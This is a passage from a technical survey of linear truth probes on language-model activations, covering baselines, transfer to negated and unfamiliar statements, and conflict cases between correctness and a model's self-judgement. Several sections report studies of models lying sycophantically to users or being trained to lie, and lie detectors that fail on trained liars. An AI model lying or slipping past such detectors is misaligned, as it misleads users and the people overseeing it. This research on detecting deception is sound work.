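Judging from the published figures, even the better probes had AUROCs of only roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the TriviaQA disagreements, compared with 0.7 to 0.75 on the full test set. The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe learned to detect what the other model knows, this information predicts the wrong result on every question in the test. The results are evidence that activations contain some model-specific information about correctness, but they probably overstate the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its success.

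Familiarity with the subject of a question accounts for much of what these probes detect. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran the model on those alone, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On the three factual datasets, the new probes' margin above chance in AUROC was 54 to 75 percent of the original probes' margin.

### The model's own output probabilities

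The last baseline uses the probed model's output. The simplest version asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), for example, shows the model six worked examples and then asks it to choose between A for "correct" and B for "incorrect". The score is

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This score can rank statements even if the model would give the same answer to all of them.

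*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper comparing probes with outputs. For the model GPT-J, the probe and the output were almost equally accurate on a set of yes-or-no questions, at 62.5 and 61.8 percent. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the probe scored 71.0 percent and the output 50.4 percent.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples, while the model received only a prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained another model, GPT2-XL, on labelled answers. Its output scored higher than a probe on the original model by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 points on science questions, but 1.7 points lower on the yes-or-no questions. They also found few cases outside CREAK in which the probe and the output confidently disagreed.

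GPT-J's 50.4 percent could mean that its output contained no information about which claims were true, or only that its threshold was badly placed.

### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues designed their main experiment to tell these two possibilities apart. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. There were 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each of which differed from a valid one by a single change, usually a negation. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right half the time.

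The problems used 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues tested each probe on a structure that was not in its training data. They also measured several baselines on the same problems:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's YES or NO answer | 0.500 |
| Text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises | 0.759 |
| Probe on activations for the conclusion without its premises | 0.817 |
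| The model's YES–NO margin | 0.887 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.964 |
| Probe on the activations of another model, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.990 |

The probe clearly beats both text-only baselines, but the fourth row shows that much of its score can be reached without checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Many invalid conclusions, especially the negated ones, were implausible on their own. For invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so on those items, at least, the activations must reflect the relation between the premises and the conclusion.

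The YES–NO margin is the model's raw score for YES minus its raw score for NO. It is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the model's final activation, so it is also a linear readout, with weights that come from the model rather than from a researcher's labelled data. Valid conclusions generally had higher margins than invalid ones. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

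The margin ranked the conclusions well enough that moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50 to 81.0 percent, with the threshold chosen on 29 structures and applied to the one left out. The earlier formula for normally distributed scores gives a similar figure, 80 percent, for an AUROC of 0.887. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, with little change in how well the margin ranked the conclusions.

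Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative:

| Diagnosis | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A different threshold for the margin |
| Verdict that the output misses | High | About 0.5 | Reading the verdict from the activations |
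| No verdict | Low | Low | Neither method |

Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a misplaced threshold, but the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin (interval 0.057 to 0.096) suggests that the output also missed a smaller part of the verdict. That lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-weight version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-weight version, but it did not disappear. The probe correctly classified 63 percent of the 82 problems that the 4-billion-weight model answered wrongly.

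A second task produced the third diagnosis. The model read a series of moves by an ant on a grid, then judged a statement about where the ant ended up. Each false position was the correct endpoint of another series, so the statement alone did not show whether it was true, and a probe without access to the moves scored 0.500. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the model had no verdict a linear probe could decode. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the output left out more of the verdict than it had in the logic problems.

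One result does not fit the three diagnoses. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with B and A, and the options were in one particular order, the AUROC of the 4-billion-weight model's margin fell to 0.03. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but the invalid ones scored higher. Moving the threshold could not fix this, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed how informative the margin was.

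### Probes and output confidence across 15 models

Template-based logic problems may not represent other tasks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared probes with outputs in 15 models of 1.7 to 405 billion weights. They took the half of each dataset's claims on which a model was most confident, meaning its probability of answering "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. On those claims, they subtracted the output's AUROC from the probe's. The table gives the median difference across models.

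| Dataset | Confident answers that were wrong | Difference-of-means probe minus output | Logistic regression probe minus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| BoolQ | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| IMDB | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| RTE | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |

The probes had their largest advantage on TruthfulQA, where the models were most often confident and wrong. Every model's probe beat its output there, but the gains varied widely. The two kinds of probe gained only 0.03 and 0.06 for the largest model, Llama-405B, compared with 0.36 and 0.44 for Gemma4-31B.

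If a model is biased towards "Yes", some of the probe's advantage in this comparison may come from how the confident half was selected. When a model gives nearly every claim a high probability of "Yes", its most confident half consists of the claims with the highest probabilities. These claims cover only part of the range of probabilities the model gives, which makes them harder to rank by probability.

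Gorbett and colleagues also measured how often two models accept the same false claim, setting each output's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as the corresponding probe. Pairs of outputs accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent for pairs of difference-of-means probes. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes making fewer errors. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs, so reading activations did not make the errors more independent. This correlation could come from misconceptions that the models share or from surface cues that mislead both probes.

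## Does the probe still work on statements unlike its training data?

A transfer test scores a probe, without refitting, on a different kind of data from its training data. It can expose cues that nobody suspected, whereas a text-only baseline can expose only the cues that its designer thought to include. If the probe relies on a cue that matches truth only in the training data, its score will drop on the new data.

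### What each kind of test can exclude

In a random held-out split, the test statements come from the same templates, topics and sources as the training statements, so any cue found throughout the dataset helps the probe as much in testing as in training. Each transfer test changes something that a random split keeps the same.

| Test | What changes | Explanation that a good score makes unlikely |
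|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual statements | The probe memorised its training statements |
| Topic | The subject matter | The probe learned vocabulary or facts specific to the training topics |
| Negation | "Not" reverses each statement's truth | The probe detects words that belong together, such as "Paris" and "France" |
| Logical form | "And" or "or" joins two statements | The probe depends on one sentence pattern |
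| Wording | The style, but not the content | The probe depends on the style of the training text |
| Context | The text before the statement | The probe gives a sentence the same score whatever precedes it |
| Task or source | Who wrote the statements, and why | The probe detects how one dataset's authors wrote their false statements |

A probe that relies on a shortcut can still score well on unfamiliar kinds of statements. Suppose half of a set of "and" statements are true, and the false ones are split equally between those with a false first part, a false second part and two false parts. A probe that detected only whether the second part was true would be right on all the true statements and two-thirds of the false ones, for an accuracy of 83 percent.

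### From new topics to negation

In their 2023 study, Azaria and Mitchell tested whether their probes transfer to new topics. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth. The table shows the accuracy for each model's best layer.

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
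| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The averages are slightly too high, because Azaria and Mitchell compared five layers on the same test topics. They suspect that the models were trained on less text about animals and elements than about cities and companies. The same kind of classifier averaged only 54 percent on activations from BERT, so the probes were probably not relying on wording alone.

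However, the statements were similar across topics. Nearly all were affirmative, and for five of the six topics Azaria and Mitchell created false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A probe could do well on every topic by detecting whether two terms belong together, without detecting truth.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this by rebuilding the probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and writing negated versions of some of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover three layers.

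| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| All affirmative statements, plus negated ones on the other topic | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

If a probe ignored the word "not", it would misjudge nearly every negated statement whose original it got right, and its accuracy would be about 18 percent, whereas a probe that tracked truth would stay near 82 percent. The actual probes fell in between, so "not" changed their scores, but much less than it would have if they tracked truth.

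In the second row, even training on the affirmative version of every test statement, along with some negations, helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. But the added negations were a small part of that data (for the test on negated facts, 550 of more than 16,000 statements, or about 3 percent), so the probe could still fit it well while handling negation badly.

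Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the method of Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe without labels by looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one. Its accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and those with "not" an average of 0.04, although about half of each were true. The probe was detecting negation, which satisfies the method's requirement as well as truth does.

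More varied training data can remove some of these shortcuts, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't remove all of them. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, so in their data "true" will nearly coincide with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe for one of these properties could also pass a negation test. Distinguishing it from a probe for truth requires conflict cases, which are statements on which the two probes would give opposite results.

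### Directions that survive negation

Marks and Tegmark responded with datasets designed to separate truth from the probability of the text, one of the properties most easily confused with it. For statements about the locations of cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the statement false.

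In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on statements translating Spanish words, where true statements were also more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less probable. Probes trained instead on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish translations for both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain this transfer, since the number comparisons and translations differ in both topic and sentence pattern.

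Marks and Tegmark explain why training on statements and their opposites helps, using a second feature besides truth, "close association". This feature is positively correlated with truth in affirmative statements about cities and negatively correlated with it in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both features, while one trained on both kinds of statement gains little from close association.

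How the two features combine depends on the model and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction for both. This fits *How High Is 0.6?*, where a probe trained on one form failed on the other far more often in the smaller model than in the larger one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned only in later layers.

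Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

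The formula shows why a probe can fail on negation even if a general truth direction exists. The difference between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) when they are affirmative and 2(t_G − t_P) when they are negated. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, its average score for true statements exceeds its average for false ones by

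2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works, though less well. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it tends to be wrong. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues estimated two directions in LLaMA3-8B, a general one (t_G) and a second one (t_P), and tested them on a topic held out from the training data. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy, while t_P did well on affirmative statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. The general direction also worked on "and" and "or" statements, which were absent from the training data. According to the slides for *Truth is Universal*, a classifier based on these directions was about 94 percent accurate in 52 scenarios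 in which a model lied.

For the held-out topics, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each test dataset's average activation before classifying. With equal numbers of true and false statements, this puts the threshold close to the right place, so the test measures only whether the probe's direction transfers. Someone classifying a single new statement has no dataset average to subtract.

### General and domain-specific directions

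Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested larger changes in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". They also built two datasets about lying:

- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The model's reply counted as a lie if it switched to that answer.
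- For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this with true and false statements. A true statement then violates the instruction, so they labelled the true statements as lies.

All the probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth.

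An AUROC of 0.28 is more informative than one of 0.55. A probe that had learned nothing relevant would score about 0.5, whereas this one ranked honest statements below dishonest ones 72 percent of the time. The likely reason is that the honest statements in its training data were the false ones, so the probe partly learned to score false statements as honest. If its scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to 34 percent accuracy, or 66 percent with the classifications reversed. That is 0.08 bits of information per statement, about 20 times as much as an AUROC of 0.55 provides. But a user would need labelled examples from the new data to know to reverse the classifications.

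When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed well on every one. They argue that a model has truth directions at every level of generality. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them, because nothing in its training data favours the general ones, and it fails elsewhere if the domain-specific part dominates. To separate the directions, they used this procedure:

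1. Train a probe on all domains together and record its direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.
3. Do the same for directions that only some of the domains share.
4. Train new probes within each domain on what is left.

The accuracy of the first direction from step 1 ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on a test about concealed insider trading. Each probe from step 4 was accurate in its own domain and close to chance in the others. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed everything that a linear probe could use to predict one kind of truth, then retrained the probes on the other kinds. The retrained probes transferred well to some domains and failed in others, which suggests that some directions are shared by only a few domains.

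A probe's accuracy after joint training does not by itself show that the model has a shared representation of truth. If each domain had its own truth direction, at right angles to the others, and activations from other domains did not vary along it, the sum of these directions would classify every domain correctly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be such a combination. Steering a smaller Llama model along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while steering along most domain-specific directions strengthened it. A better test of a shared direction is whether the probe works on a domain left out of its training data.

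Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict transfer between two domains from the similarity of the probes trained on them. The usual measure, the cosine of the angle between the two probe directions, explained 56 percent of the variation in AUROC. A version weighted by how much the test activations vary along each direction explained 98 percent. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain separates that domain's classes almost perfectly, so it is less surprising that this correlation predicts AUROC so well. Computing it also requires labelled data from the new domain, so users without such data can't use it to predict transfer.

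Training a model further can change how well a probe transfers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

A similar problem affects lie detectors when the reason for lying changes. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on models that a prompt had told or tempted to lie, and on 13 models trained to lie. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 81–85 percent on the prompted models to 50–65 percent on the trained ones. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a language model that judged the trained models' written reasoning reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify what those models believed.

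### Style, subject and source

Most transfer tests change several things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. Mishra and colleagues changed one thing at a time when testing their medical truth probes. They trained the probes on textbook-style questions from the MedQA dataset, and the average AUROC across four models was 0.775 on held-out questions of that kind. To change only the style, they tested the probes on rewritten versions of the same questions.

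| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA, an Indian entrance exam | 0.21 |

The reported drop for style is probably too small, because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of up to 0.16, more than the drop for the MMLU questions. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 in the three non-textbook styles. The probes also tended to classify correct answers as incorrect when they contained an explicit negation, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's did.

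On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models, and 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller ones. Performance on the rewritten questions was therefore a reasonable guide to performance on real patients' language for the larger models, but not for the smaller ones.

The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.60 on MedMCQA. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. The combined effects of style and specialty were also too small to explain the drop. By elimination, they suggest that the cause is how exam writers wrote the wrong answers, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, part of what the probes learned was specific to MedQA's wrong answers.

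### What comes before the statement

Unlike the other changes, added context can alter whether a statement is true. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true after "Four children are playing in some water". A truth probe should therefore score the statement higher after that sentence, but an unrelated sentence should not change the score.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how probes respond to relevant and irrelevant context in four models. They scored a statement by itself and after a relevant premise, and called the difference the premise effect. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, measured how far the score moved from the statement's score by itself, and divided that change by the premise effect to get an error. Suppose a probe gives a statement a probability of 0.50 by itself,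 0.80 after a relevant premise and 0.65 after random characters. The error is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, so the random characters have half as much effect as the relevant premise.

The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant context often changed their scores too. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the data. A probe tested only on isolated sentences may therefore score the same sentences differently in the middle of a conversation.

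### Probes designed to transfer

One way to improve transfer is to prevent the probe from using superficial features of an answer during training. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, did this by changing what the probe predicts. They took a model's own answers to trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate:

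| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
| Wrong answer | Inappropriate | Appropriate |

The four combinations were equally common in training, so each answer was equally likely to come with an appropriate word or an inappropriate one. The answer's length or style therefore can't predict the label by itself, and neither can the added word.

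Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from the end of the answer, without an added word. All the probes were small neural networks. The table shows their AUROCs.

| Model and probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, four combinations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
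| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, four combinations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, four combinations | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe scored higher than the other probe on TriviaQA but lower on both new datasets. A researcher who chose between the two by their scores on held-out TriviaQA questions would have picked the one that transferred worse. The new labels may not be the only reason the other probe transferred better, because the two kinds of probe also use activations from different token positions.

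On the four-combination task, the neural networks beat linear probes in five of the six transfer tests. Bhandari and colleagues infer that a single linear direction misses part of the model's information about correctness. But the networks may have done better because the task requires combining two pieces of information, each of which is linearly decodable. If the activations represent the answer's correctness and the added word along separate directions, a neural network can compute whether the two match, but no weighted sum of them can.

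Another approach is to train on many datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues' *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* tested whether probes detect a general awareness of facts or only patterns specific to each dataset. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent in accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks.

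### How to run a leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

With several datasets, a researcher can use each of them in turn as the unfamiliar one:

1. Group related datasets, so that statements and their negations or paraphrases stay together.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Use only the other groups to choose the layer, the penalty on large weights and the threshold.
4. Refit the probe on those groups, with an equal number of statements from each dataset so that no large one dominates.
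5. Score the probe on the group set aside, reporting both AUROC and accuracy at the chosen threshold.
6. Repeat for every group, and report each score as well as the average.

The margin of error for average accuracy depends mainly on the number of groups of statements, such as topics, rather than the number of statements. Azaria and Mitchell had thousands of statements but only six topics. If we treat those topics as a sample of possible topics, the 95 percent interval around their 71 percent average for OPT-6.7b runs from about 61 to 80 percent. Accuracy on any single new topic could fall well outside that range.

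### How to read a failed transfer

A drop in accuracy may be only a threshold problem, so the first thing to check is AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes for OPT on 245 statements that the model had generated. At layer 28, accuracy was 64 percent with the usual threshold of 0.5, but AUROC was 0.76. Choosing a new threshold using 30 percent of these statements raised accuracy on the rest to 71 percent.

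If AUROC has fallen too, the model may not have learned the new material, the probe's direction may be specific to its training data, or there may be no general truth direction. Two more probes help distinguish these explanations. One is trained on part of the new dataset and tested on the rest. The other is trained on a wide range of datasets that does not include the new one.

| Probe trained on the new dataset | Probe trained on many other datasets | Most likely explanation |
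|---|---|---|
| Low AUROC | Low AUROC | The model does not know the material, or does not represent its truth in a linear form |
| High AUROC | High AUROC | The original probe picked a direction specific to its training data |
| High AUROC | Low AUROC | The datasets share no truth direction, or the training data was not varied enough to find it |

The probe trained on the new dataset could still get a high AUROC from a superficial cue in that dataset, so it needs the same text-only baselines as any other probe. Asking the model about the new statements separately checks whether it knows the material.

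When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on medical questions from MedMCQA and tested them on MedQA, the AUROC was only 0.607. Probes trained on MedQA itself averaged 0.775 on held-out questions, so the models' activations contained usable information about those answers, along a direction that the MedMCQA probes missed. The models' lack of medical knowledge therefore can't fully explain the failure. This failure between one pair of datasets doesn't show whether some other direction would work for both exams.

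## Does the probe read what the model believes or what is true?

A transfer test can expose a cue that matches truth in only one dataset, but several properties match truth almost everywhere. A model usually judges true statements to be true and gives them higher probabilities than false ones. In most prompts, the true answer is also the one the user expects. A probe trained on true and false statements could have learned any of these properties. If two of them give the same label to every training item, even perfect accuracy on similar items cannot show which one the probe learned.

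If a model misjudges only a few test statements, a probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the model's verdict can have nearly the same overall accuracy. Suppose the model judges 950 of 1,000 statements correctly. One probe matches the truth 75 percent of the time and the other matches the model's verdict 75 percent of the time, and neither rate depends on whether the model is right. The truth probe is 75 percent accurate. The verdict probe is right on 75 percent of the 950 statements and 25 percent of the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 72.5 percent, and the difference between the probes is within the margin of error. On the 50 statements the model misjudges, called conflict cases, the truth probe is 75 percent accurate and the verdict probe is 25 percent accurate.

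### Correct answers that the model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built conflict cases for correctness and self-judgement, which is the model's own verdict, when asked, on whether an answer is correct. The questions were mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a character in a film. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, Lu followed these steps:

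1. Ask the model each question eight times, and keep the questions that it answered both correctly and wrongly.
2. Choose one correct and one wrong answer at random, and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. In a separate turn, ask "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and compare the probabilities of Yes and No.
4. Keep the pair only if the probability of Yes is at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

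The activations come from before the judgement question, so a probe cannot read the verdict from the model's reply to it. The answers fall into four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

In cells B and C, the model's judgement of its answer conflicts with whether the answer is correct. A probe that reads correctness should score correct answers the model rejects above wrong answers it endorses, and a probe that reads self-judgement should do the opposite.

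Lu computed a direction for each property from the average activations of the four cells:

correctness direction = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

self-judgement direction = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

The correctness direction is the difference in means between correct and wrong answers, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged. The self-judgement direction is the difference in means between endorsed and rejected answers, calculated separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, where A is the set of correct, endorsed answers and D is the set of wrong, rejected ones. A difference-of-means probe would find this direction if correctness and self-judgement agreed on all its training data.

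A simple approximation shows how such a probe would treat conflict cases. Let *c* be the change in activation associated with correctness and *e* the change associated with endorsement, so that

activation ≈ μ + o c + s e + o s i

where *o* is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, *s* is +1 for endorsed answers and −1 for rejected ones, and *i* is an interaction between the two. The correctness direction is then 2*c*, the self-judgement direction is 2*e*, and their sum is 2(*c* + *e*). The interaction cancels in all three. On average, the summed direction scores wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones by

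2(c + e) · 2(e − c) = 4(|e|² − |c|²)

The probe therefore follows whichever property has the larger effect on the activations. Bürger and colleagues' formula for negated statements has the same structure.

Lu also fitted ordinary difference-of-means probes to all the retained answers, using only correctness labels. The table shows how often these probes scored a wrong but endorsed answer above a correct but rejected one from the other kind of question. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers.

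| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on films | Trained on films, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

All eight figures are above 0.5, so every probe tracked the model's verdict more closely than the facts, even though none was trained on the verdicts. If the probes were scored as detectors of correctness on the same answers, their AUROCs would range from 0.126 to 0.433.

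Separating the two directions did not produce a working correctness probe, as the correctness direction had AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441 for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The self-judgement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. It still transferred better than the correctness direction in every case after Lu adjusted for the probability and length of each answer. The pattern also held on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

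Even on held-out questions of the same kind, the correctness direction ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected in seven of eight tests. In the approximation above, its score for correct but rejected answers minus its score for wrong but endorsed ones is 4(|c|² − c · e). This difference is negative if the effect of endorsement overlaps strongly with that of correctness. Such an overlap could arise because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how firmly the model endorses an answer. If the model endorses correct answers more firmly than wrong ones, comparing correct and wrong answers among those it endorses still picks up the strength of endorsement.

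When Lu compared answers to the same question and held self-judgement constant, correct answers still scored higher on the correctness direction in all eight transfers. Self-judgement affected the score two to four times as much as correctness did.

### Is self-judgement the same as belief?

Lu's results are evidence against the claim that these probes detect truth itself. They offer some support for the view that the probes read beliefs, because a probe that reads beliefs should make the same mistakes as the model. But the conflict cases were selected because the model misjudges them. If a familiar-sounding name misleads both the model and the probe, the probe will appear to follow the model's judgement even though it isn't reading a belief. Lu notes that self-judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency or a response habit.

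The rates at which models endorsed their own answers give another reason for caution. These are the rates for mathematics, calculated from Lu's counts:

| Model | Correct answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 75% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 23% |

If self-judgements were beliefs, Qwen2.5-14B would disbelieve more than half of the correct answers it wrote in this sample. It is probably biased towards No instead, much as the small Qwen3 model that answered YES to every logic problem was biased towards Yes. Such a bias changes which answers count as conflict cases, but it does not reverse the ranking, because endorsed answers still have higher probabilities of Yes than rejected ones.

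The models' verdicts also depended on the form of the question. Lu repeated the MMLU judgements with X and Y as the possible replies, averaging over both assignments of the letters to "correct" and "incorrect". The number of wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed rose from 128 to 857 for OLMo-3-7B and fell from 189 to 32 for Qwen2.5-7B. A belief about an exam question should not depend on which letters the model has to reply with. The self-judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all 16 tests with the new wording, but some intervals were very wide because two models rejected only 4 and 13 correct answers on MMLU.

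Gorbett and colleagues compared truth probes with models' confident outputs and found that a probe can also contain information that the model's answer lacks. This doesn't contradict Lu's results, because Gorbett and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and did not restrict the test to conflict cases. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they call what their probes read "pre-reasoning belief". A model may reach a different verdict after reasoning, so a belief label also depends on whether the researcher asks before or after the model reasons.

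### Probability, personas and instructions

Conflict cases can also test other explanations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets that each set truth against a different property.

| Property | How the dataset sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| Probability | Worked examples follow a rule that rewards false answers, which makes a false answer more likely |
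| Persona's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

They tested probes with several kinds of training data on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows AUROCs for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

| Training data | Probability | Persona's belief | Compliance |
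|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negated ones | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, as replies in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements in a chat, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on the persona test. The first probe in the table was trained on simple statements about cities and translations, yet it almost always preferred the wrong answer in the brackets the instructions asked for.

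Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. They added training questions whose wrong answer was both the compliant one and the more probable one, so only truth predicted the labels across all the training data. They say the probe's perfect scores are not very surprising, since they chose the training data to separate these properties. Better evidence comes from a test in which the model played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When honest and false replies followed the same persona prompt, the new probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the probe in the second row.

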